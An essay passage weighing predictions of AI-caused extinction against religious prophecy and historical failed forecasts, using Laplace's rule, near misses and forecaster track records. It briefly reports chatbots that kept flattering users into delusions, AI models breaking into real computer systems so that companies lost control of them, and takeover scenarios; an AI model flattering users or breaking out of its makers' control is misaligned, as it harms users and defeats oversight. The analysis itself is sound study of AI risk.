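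In a 1997 article, O'Leary applied his model to a forecast with no religious content. Iben Browning, a consultant, had predicted a major earthquake around New Madrid, Missouri, in early December 1990, causing a panic across the Midwest. O'Leary found the same patterns of reasoning as in religious prophecy and concluded that prophecy and prediction are hard to separate. The earthquake didn't happen, but New Madrid does lie on a dangerous fault that produced several huge earthquakes in 1811 and 1812. Studying Browning's rhetoric could explain why people believed him but not how dangerous the fault was, which only geological evidence could establish.

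### The TESCREAL family

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres asked in 2024 how AGI had become such a dominant goal. Their answer, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, is that one family of movements supplied both the hopes and the fears. TESCREAL is an acronym of their names. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical reply, defines them roughly as follows:

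- transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example by living indefinitely;
- extropianism, the belief that they should settle space and create or become new kinds of mind;
- singularitarianism, the belief that superhuman intelligence will arrive fairly soon;
- cosmism, which is nearly the same as extropianism;
- rationalism, a community founded by Yudkowsky that tries to improve people's reasoning;
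- effective altruism, a community that uses evidence to do as much good as possible;
- longtermism, the belief that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres trace the family back to the eugenics of the early twentieth century, whose supporters wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, the same movements promise that AGI will bring utopia and warn that it will end humanity if somebody builds it badly.

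The social connections are real. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Torres describes the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Yudkowsky helped found in 2006. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke there in 2010, shortly before they co-founded DeepMind. Peter Thiel, an investor who also helped found the summit, put $1.85 million into the company after Hassabis approached him. Torres says that people who helped start the race for AGI and now offer to manage it are like someone who drills a hole in a boat and then announces that "the only way to avoid drowning is to make me captain".

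The comparison suits the heads of AI companies better than it suits Yudkowsky, who doesn't want anyone to build the machine. Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats people who accept one of the seven beliefs as if they accepted them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle the galaxy. Gebru and Torres also group Yudkowsky with Marc Andreessen, although Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen thinks delaying it leads to deaths. According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, and so is closer to Yudkowsky on policy than Andreessen is.

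Brennan grants that the label can still be useful. A medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common, such as believing that citizens should elect their leaders. Yudkowsky and Andreessen similarly agree that AI will largely determine the future, that the future will soon become very strange, and that minds descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Torres calls the family a "new, secular religion" invented by atheists who missed the hope religion had offered. Brennan answers that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving this world, and that if this makes a community religious, religion isn't such a bad thing.

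### A worldview or an argument?

Sigal Samuel, a journalist trained in philosophy, found it strangely hard to weigh Yudkowsky and Soares's book against the view that AI is a normal technology. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, she compares the experience to seeing the drawing that looks like a rabbit and then a duck, but never both at once. She concludes that each side has a worldview, in which assumptions, evidence, ways of predicting and values fit tightly together. A reader who admires the whole worldview may miss a faulty part or a value they don't share.

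In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) partly test this idea. They used several language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI, and found 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. But LeCun expects gradual progress, with each new danger producing countermeasures. Yampolskiy compares keeping a superintelligence safe for ever to building a perpetual motion machine. He thinks the software would have to stay free of errors for a century or more while it rewrote itself, and that there might be no chance to recover from the first serious failure.

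This counts against the idea that people disagree about extinction because they hold different values. Values mattered much more when guests discussed whether an AI companion can be a real friend. But the guests on one podcast may be unusual, and they left about 42 per cent of their value judgements unstated, so the language models had to infer them. The result is also compatible with most of what Samuel says, because the worldviews she describes include ways of making predictions. She advises picking each story apart and examining the pieces, and one can examine Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in the same way, though it may also reflect a worldview.

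### One book against the pattern

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a good text to compare with the apocalyptic story because its title sounds like a prophecy. Yudkowsky and Soares do expect a sudden break, and they belong to a fairly small group that has warned about it for years. But a small group is the first to notice any danger, as two chemists were when they warned the world about the ozone layer.

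The idea of a corrupt present is harder to find in Yudkowsky and Soares, who think AI companies are reckless but want the present world to continue. Berger believes that Miller's followers and others like them felt an "overpowering desire for a cataclysmic end of the world", and criticises O'Leary for neglecting it. Yudkowsky and Soares are unlikely to feel that desire, since they are campaigning for a treaty to prevent the end.

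The book's forecast includes no judgement. A superintelligence kills the people who warned about it along with the people who built it, and it has no moral reason for doing so, so no one is spared for believing the warning.

Yudkowsky does hope for a kind of paradise. He told Samuel that a superintelligence with the right values would be desirable, because it could help humanity reach other solar systems before the sun dies. But he thinks engineers are very far from knowing how to build one, and the ban he wants would put it off indefinitely.

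Traditional prophets also offered remedies, so proposing one doesn't set these predictions apart from religious prophecy. Rayner points out in *Culture and the Credibility of Catastrophe* that prophecies of doom often urge people to reform to avert the disaster. In the Book of Jonah, the people of Nineveh repent and God spares the city. The difference is in how the remedy would work. Nineveh had to change God's mind, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want inspectors to monitor computer chips, and other people can investigate whether that would stop a determined government.

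Yudkowsky and Soares state probabilities, but these are so high that they do little to separate this book from prophecy. Yudkowsky has put the odds of extinction at 99.5 per cent if somebody builds a superintelligence, and Soares puts them above 95 per cent. Soares objects to the word "risk", because nobody in a car heading for a cliff discusses "gravity risk". Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10 per cent leaves far more room for doubt. The book also doesn't say when extinction would happen. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise it for making claims that nobody can prove wrong. They are hardly neutral, since their company aims to automate human work, but an undated forecast of extinction is hard to check before it is too late.

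Parts of the argument are easier to check. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that training an AI doesn't reliably give it the aims its makers want. Samuel describes chatbots that kept flattering their users, sometimes into delusions, after companies had tried to stop them. This is only modest evidence about a superintelligence. But researchers can study such failures, and a training method that reliably prevented them would weaken the book's case, whereas nobody could test a private revelation this way.

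### Where an idea comes from

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, concludes from the religious parallels that warnings about AI matter less for policy and are more interesting "as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". This is the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". Some astronomers disliked the theory partly because it reminded them of Genesis. In the 1960s radio astronomers found radiation left over from the hot early universe, which convinced most of their colleagues that something like Lemaître's theory was right.

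Critics also have to show that the belief came from religion. Jones (2022), in *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, compares the usual reasoning to seeing a neighbour's wet driveway and concluding that it has rained, when the neighbour may have used a sprinkler. Similarly, a writer can imagine a catastrophe after reading about wars rather than Revelation. Jones would call a secular text apocalyptic only if it explicitly mentions religious apocalyptic texts, figures or ideas. Earlier predictions such as Protestant readings of the 1858 cable and Hutchins's "good news of damnation" come much closer to meeting this standard than a forecast based on computer chips and training methods, which doesn't meet it just by predicting a catastrophe. Jones admits that his rule will miss some real influences, but he thinks scholars should then say that they don't know.

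A prediction's origins can still matter. If people find stories about the end of the world attractive whether or not they are true, they may accept weak evidence for one. Levy (2024), in *Dreaming of the End of the World*, thought this justified some suspicion and suggested looking at how believers behave. In a 2012 poll, 8 per cent of people worldwide said the world would end that December, but few seem to have visited their families or taken out large loans. Levy thought most were enjoying a story. Climate scientists, by contrast, gather evidence under hostile scrutiny, and some have decided not to have children. Levy thought it was too soon to say which group the experts who fear AI resemble.

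Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon both acted against their own financial interests, so by Levy's test at least some of the people making these predictions believe what they say. Levy also argues that very few people will truly believe in an apocalypse without good evidence. That is less reassuring for AI risk, because organisations that work on it attract people who are already convinced. The 2023 survey of AI researchers is more useful, because it suggests that the fear isn't confined to a small group of devotees.

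The sociologist James Hughes, in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, thinks that religious habits of mind can lead people to underestimate a catastrophe as well as exaggerate it, and that knowing about these habits can help people assess the danger more soberly. To do that, they would need to find the step in someone's reasoning where the evidence is too weak for the conclusion. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* suggests that religious narratives led the philosopher Toby Ord to overrate the danger of AI compared with climate change. That may be so, but to correct Ord's estimate, a critic would need to show which of his reasons is wrong.

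People who expect no catastrophe may have inherited a religious story too. As Jones describes, the philosopher Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern belief in progress descends from the Jewish and Christian belief that history is moving towards a goal. If a religious origin discredits Yudkowsky's fears, it should also discredit Andreessen's confidence that AI will save the world. Another philosopher, Hans Blumenberg, rejected this account. He argued that an apocalypse breaks into history from outside, while progress develops from what is already there. By his standard, even an intelligence explosion looks more like very fast progress than like an apocalypse, since it would develop from a machine that people built.

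### After a missed date

The comparison with religion is more helpful for understanding what happens when a predicted date passes. Miller's followers settled on 22 October 1844 for Christ's return, but he did not appear. Some decided that the date was right but marked an event in heaven, and they went on to found the Adventist churches. Later preachers were more careful. Hal Lindsey, whose *The Late Great Planet Earth* was a bestseller in the 1970s, suggested 1988 as a reasonable date for Christ to take believers up to heaven. Reilly observes that Lindsey's system was tentative enough to survive when nothing happened.

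*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) challenges the common belief that failure makes believers more fervent. That belief comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a study led by the psychologist Leon Festinger of a group near Chicago that expected flying saucers to rescue its members from a flood in December 1954. The study reported that the members recruited more eagerly after the flood failed to come. Kelly used newly opened archives to show that the group had been recruiting before the date, and that it soon abandoned the prophecy and broke up. One of the original researchers had also posed as a spiritual authority. A historian quoted in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* replies that the leader and her closest followers became more committed to their belief in UFOs, even if they stopped believing in the flood prophecy.

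Kelly's other article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, concludes that most religious groups collapse after a failed prophecy, and that scholars had missed this because the surviving groups are easier to find. Groups that base their predictions on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better than those that depend on one person's revelations. If a prediction calculated from the Bible fails, believers can blame the calculation and still trust the Bible.

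AI forecasters rely on science, an even more widely accepted authority, which may help to explain why people still expect superintelligence after so many predicted dates have passed. But people also keep a sound theory when one calculation goes wrong, so persistence alone doesn't show that the forecasters are behaving like a sect. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, and that he now expected the decisive change around 2030. Miller's followers also changed their date, but Kokotajlo changed his before the deadline had passed, by comparing his scenario with what AI systems could actually do, and faster progress could have moved his date earlier.

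## Do past failed predictions show that today's are wrong?

Daniel Kokotajlo changed his forecast before its date arrived, but many people who predicted catastrophe in the past were wrong, and their dates passed without one. Some critics think this history is a good reason to doubt the warnings about AI. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, takes his examples from serious people. H. G. Wells wrote around the end of the Second World War that the end of life was close and "cannot be evaded". The American ambassador Joseph Grew thought a war with the Soviet Union was "as certain as anything in this world". In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving towards a nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it.

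In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, James Lewis adds failed predictions about subjects other than war. *The New Republic* announced an age of famine in 1964. In the early 1970s, some writers thought the earth could not support four billion people, and it now has more than eight billion.

The strongest version of this argument is about experts, not AI. Morgenthau and many of the others knew a great deal about international politics and had reasons that seemed good at the time, but they all made mistakes in the same direction. So when today's experts have seemingly good reasons to expect a catastrophe, a reader should suspect a similar mistake, even if she can't find it.

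Some of the failures on these lists are doubtful. Lewis includes a pundit's 2019 forecast of a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions of people, because Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. But that is roughly the number of deaths governments reported, and the World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million more people than usual died in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the forecast was much closer than Lewis suggests. Mueller includes a 1982 bestseller, *The Fate of the Earth*, which said people would soon have to choose between extinction and abolishing nuclear weapons. Neither has happened, which counts against the claim that people had to choose, but the book did not predict that they would choose extinction.

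### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Suppose that each prediction of catastrophe has the same unknown chance *p* of coming true, and that before seeing any results we consider every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance that *n* predictions in a row fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging over all the values of *p*, and giving more weight to those that make *n* failures likely, the chance that the next prediction comes true is

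1/(*n* + 2)

After ten failures this is 1/12, or about 8 per cent, and after a hundred it is about 1 per cent. So even a reader who knows nothing about AI except that ten earlier predictions failed shouldn't conclude that the next one is certain to fail. The 8 per cent is close to Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI, but only by coincidence, since he did not get his figure by counting old predictions.

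Before any trials, when *n* is 0, the rule gives a chance of 1/2, which is absurdly high for the end of civilisation. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes this objection and recommends starting with a lower figure, based on common sense or on similar cases. If the first prediction has a chance of 1 in *k*, one simple version of the rule gives 1/(*n* + *k*) after *n* failures. Ten failures then reduce a starting estimate of 10 per cent to 5 per cent, but reduce one of 1 per cent only to about 0.9 per cent, because a reader who starts that low already expects nearly all such predictions to fail.

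The rule also treats the predictions as independent, but many aren't. The warnings about famine in 1964 and about overpopulation in the early 1970s were largely the same warning. If ten failures are really five repeated predictions, Laplace's original rule gives 1/7, or about 14 per cent, instead of 8.

More seriously, the chance of disaster may not stay the same. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor is sceptical of nearly every modern prediction of doom, but he accepts that technology's power to destroy has grown since the First World War. If the danger grows with that power, our survival so far is not a reliable guide to the future.

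Even if the chance did stay the same, the risks would add up. Nick Bostrom has compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without looking. White balls are fairly harmless technologies, and a black ball is one that leads to extinction. *A toy model for technological existential risk* applies Laplace's rule to this urn, from which people have not yet drawn a black ball. If they have drawn 1,000 white ones, the next ball has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being black, but the chance of at least one black ball in the next 1,000 draws is about 50 per cent.

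### Would anyone be left to keep count?

Someone who fears AI could reply that a record of failed predictions of extinction is bound to look reassuring, because if one had come true, nobody would be alive to record it.

This reply doesn't explain why lesser catastrophes haven't happened. Many people would have survived to record the predicted collapse of Britain under German bombing, or the predicted famines. If the world had often been close to extinction, we would also expect to find smaller disasters, such as a nuclear war that destroyed a few cities, but no such war has happened since 1945.

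The reply can be disputed even for predictions of extinction. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a man who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and survives. The man couldn't have observed any other outcome, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can fail because people listened to it. Showing this requires evidence that the warning led people to act and that their action reduced the danger. The ozone layer is a well-documented case. Chemists warned that certain gases would deplete it, governments cited their work when they restricted those gases, and the amount in the air then fell. In 2009 NASA scientists simulated a world that had kept producing more of the gases, and about two-thirds of the ozone in their model was gone by 2065, so the ozone layer's survival does not show that the warning was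 wrong.

It is doubtful whether warnings of famine helped prevent it. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. India did, thanks to the Green Revolution, which combined new kinds of wheat and rice with fertiliser and irrigation. Fear of hunger was one reason governments and foundations paid for this work, but plant breeders had begun it in the 1940s, and Indian farmers were planting the new wheat before Ehrlich's book came out. Ehrlich also called for ending emergency food aid to India, which he considered hopeless. If governments had taken this advice, his warning might have helped cause a famine. He never claimed that it had prevented one, and said in 2015 that his language would be "even more apocalyptic today".

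Mueller quotes a *New York Times* editorial's argument that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to", and he takes this as a reason for calm. But people usually decide to restrain something because somebody has warned them about it, so the argument supports listening to warnings as much as ignoring them.

### Near misses

A near miss can reveal a danger that doesn't appear in a list of disasters, just as a driver who has fallen asleep at the wheel five times is unsafe even if he has never crashed. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. Suppose there have been ten such incidents since 1945, and each had a 1 in 10 chance of starting a nuclear war. The chance of getting through all ten without one would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per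 cent, so the absence of nuclear war wouldn't be very surprising even though the danger was great.

It is hard to judge how close a near miss came to disaster. Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the alarm, in which case the chance of war was well below 1 in 10. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman describes a case that is just as hard to judge. A Japanese doomsday cult sent expeditions to Africa to look for Ebola but failed to get the virus. In 1995 it released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground instead, killing twelve people. Bregman fears that a chatbot could help a similar group today. The case shows that some people want to kill on an enormous scale, but also that a rich group with trained scientists found it hard to do so.

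The break-ins by AI models in 2026 are better evidence about AI, because companies lost control of systems they had built. But the break-ins fell far short of causing human extinction, and nobody knows how many more things would have to go wrong for that to happen.

### Is AI a different kind of case?

Every new technology differs from earlier ones, so people who say that AI is different need to name a difference that matters. The most plausible one is that an AI can take steps that nobody ordered. A bomber needs a crew, and deterrence works on governments because they fear retaliation. An AI might not be afraid of anything, so we can't infer much about what it would do from the fact that governments have held back from nuclear war. This weakens the argument from history, but showing that AI is dangerous would still require evidence about AI.

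Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think AI is a special case. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nobody can use past observations to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, because there is no reference class, or set of similar cases. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, this also counts against Mueller, because his failed predictions aren't a suitable reference class either.

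Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used several comparisons to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2070. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which comparisons he used and how he combined them. The choice of comparison therefore matters far more than whether someone counts ten failed predictions or twenty. Most of his comparisons did not support a chance of extinction above 50 per cent, so Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares need their specific argument about AI to justify a chance above 95 per cent.

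### Technical and political forecasts

Many predictions combine a technical forecast about what a machine will be able to do with a political forecast about how people will respond. Counting whole predictions as right or wrong also hides this useful difference.

| Technology | Technical forecast | Result | Political forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | A cable will carry messages across the Atlantic almost at once | Right, after several failed attempts | Quick explanations will end war | Wrong |
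| Aircraft | Bombers will be able to destroy cities | Right, though planners greatly overestimated the deaths in Britain | Bombing will quickly force a country to give up | Wrong about Britain and Germany |
| Atomic energy | The Soviet Union will have a bomb in about five years | Right; it took four | Nations will unite or perish | Neither has happened |

The technical forecasts did much better than the political ones. One reason is that people can respond to a forecast by building shelters, signing a treaty or ignoring it, while the physics of a uranium atom stays the same. The political forecasters also tended to assume that one machine would outweigh everything else people cared about.

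This comparison makes technical forecasters look better than they were, because it leaves out Marconi's wireless fertiliser and the cheap atomic electricity that David Lilienthal hoped for. In *Futurist predictions*, the software engineer Dan Luu checked old forecasts by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Luu used the list to avoid picking only foolish forecasts, and found that the forecasts were generally wrong. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, predicted in 2001 that people would have unlimited lifespans by 2011. The technical forecasts in the table that came true mostly extended something that engineers or scientists had already shown could work.

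A prediction that AI will cause extinction includes technical forecasts about how capable AI will become and whether training can give it the right aims, and a political forecast about whether governments and companies will stop in time. The record of past predictions gives little reason to trust anyone who is sure of the political forecast, including people who are sure that a treaty is impossible.

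### Promises of peace

If failed predictions of doom count against Yudkowsky, failed predictions of peace should count against people who expect AI to unite the world. Morse, Nobel, Orville Wright, Marconi and Ford each expected an invention to end war or make it very unlikely, and all five were wrong. Laplace's rule gives the next such prediction a 1 in 7 chance of being right. This is probably too generous, because a prediction that war will end fails if one war breaks out anywhere, so it needs nearly everyone to cooperate.

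Promises of prosperity have a better record. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, Schlott (2026) sees history as a reminder that technology makes lives better, and on average this has been true. Food is much more plentiful than Ehrlich expected, for instance. But we can infer little about the worst case from an average. A technology could improve most people's lives for decades and still carry a small risk of killing everyone. Nuclear medicine and nuclear weapons came from the same physics, and CSIS's Lewis believes the weapons carry such a risk.

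### The record of the sceptics

In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) argues that the sceptics who predicted AI would stall sound reasonable but keep being wrong. He says readers should listen to the people who have warned about AI for ten years, because their frightening forecasts keep being right.

His main example of a sceptic is Ed Zitron, a writer who in 2024 called generative AI a dead-end technology that had peaked. Bregman reports that Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found all but one wrong. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu notes that Zitron thought Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot so unrealistic that the company should fire its chief executive. Gemini reached 750 million. Luu also notes that Zitron called Meta a dying company in November 2024, and that its revenue grew by 22 per cent the following year.

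Luu's sample has limits. He had ChatGPT list the predictions, without asking specifically for wrong ones, and then dropped those that nobody could test. He also thinks his post almost certainly contains errors. But he defended Zitron where he thought critics had been unfair. They had mocked Zitron for predicting that OpenAI would collapse, but Zitron had written that it would either collapse or raise much more money, and it did raise much more.

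Zitron is only one sceptic, and an unusually confident one. The choice of example matters because enthusiasts have also made predictions that are easy to criticise. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that this didn't happen, and that Musk now expects AI to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus had offered to bet a million dollars against the earlier forecast, and would have won.

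Enthusiasts have long been wrong about dates. The website *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) lists Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would, within twenty years, be able to do any work a man can do. It also lists Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer beat the champion in 1997. Ball uses the poor record of people who work in AI as a reason to distrust their warnings, but the chess forecast was wrong only about the date, and its failure by 1968 did not show that computers would never beat the champion.

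A forecasting tournament gives a fairer comparison than a few famous forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including experts and superforecasters with excellent records on other subjects, to predict progress in AI and other fields. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025. The forecasters weren't pessimistic about all technology, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable power to be much cheaper than it turned out to be. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that continued the current trend, which fits Bregman's explanation that the people who were right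 about AI had mostly extended a line on a graph.

Sceptical judgements still go out of date quickly. In December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* concluded that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or uncontrollable lethal behaviour in AI, and called current models narrow. Less than a year later, one Claude model had helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis and others had broken into real computer systems, which made it hard to call Claude models narrow. Bregman reports that OpenAI had also published more than 700 papers with solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics. He also cites an investigation by METR, an independent research group, which found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up. This may be an early form of self-improvement, though it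 doesn't show that the process can continue without people. Nobody has yet observed lethal behaviour of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares expect, but they expect it from a superintelligence, so its absence so far is weak evidence either way.

Bregman's best counterexample is Kokotajlo, who correctly predicted in 2021 that by 2026 hundreds of millions of people would be talking to chatbots regularly and AI agents would be doing tasks on the web. Bregman also writes that the world is now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, but his source is the forecasters' own assessment on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario.

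None of this shows that the same people are right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how much existential risk they expected. Someone can correctly predict that AI will do mathematics and be wrong about whether it will kill people. Bregman and Mueller both stretch their evidence, Bregman by applying a record of forecasts about capability to a catastrophe, and Mueller by applying a record of forecasts about war and famine to AI.

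### How far the record should move a reader

Mueller jokes that if people are still here in ten years, those who gave AI a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity will claim to have been "90 percent right". He is right that such a forecast is hard to refute. Suppose a reader thinks the risk over the decade is equally likely to be 10 per cent or zero. Surviving the decade should lower her confidence in the 10 per cent figure only from 50 to about 47 per cent. If the two possibilities were instead 95 per cent and zero, survival should lower her confidence in the 95 per cent figure from 50 to about 5 per cent.

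Failed predictions therefore count heavily against people who were nearly certain, such as Morgenthau, and much less against the signatories of the 1955 manifesto, who called the worst results of a hydrogen-bomb war possible rather than certain. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain too, but only about what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence, so years without one don't test their forecast.

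The *AI 2027* scenario is easier to test. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, noted in late November that 2027 was only about six weeks away, and that *AI 2027* had called it the most likely year. But that was the most likely year for AGI, and the extinction in the scenario comes in 2030. Palladium reports that its authors' median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2032, so they thought AGI would probably arrive after 2027. If 2027 passes without AGI, that would be mild evidence against their forecasts, and several more years without it would be much stronger evidence.

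Suppose a reader would have given a warning like Hubinger's a 10 per cent chance before hearing about any failures, and decides that five of the old predictions are similar enough to count. The modified version of Laplace's rule lowers that chance to 1/(5 + 10), or about 7 per cent. Anyone who would take a 10 per cent risk of extinction seriously should take a 7 per cent risk seriously too. To go much lower, she would need evidence about AI itself, for example that there is a reliable way to give a very capable system the aims its makers intended. Wells, Grew and Morgenthau's mistakes about war don't show whether such a method exists.
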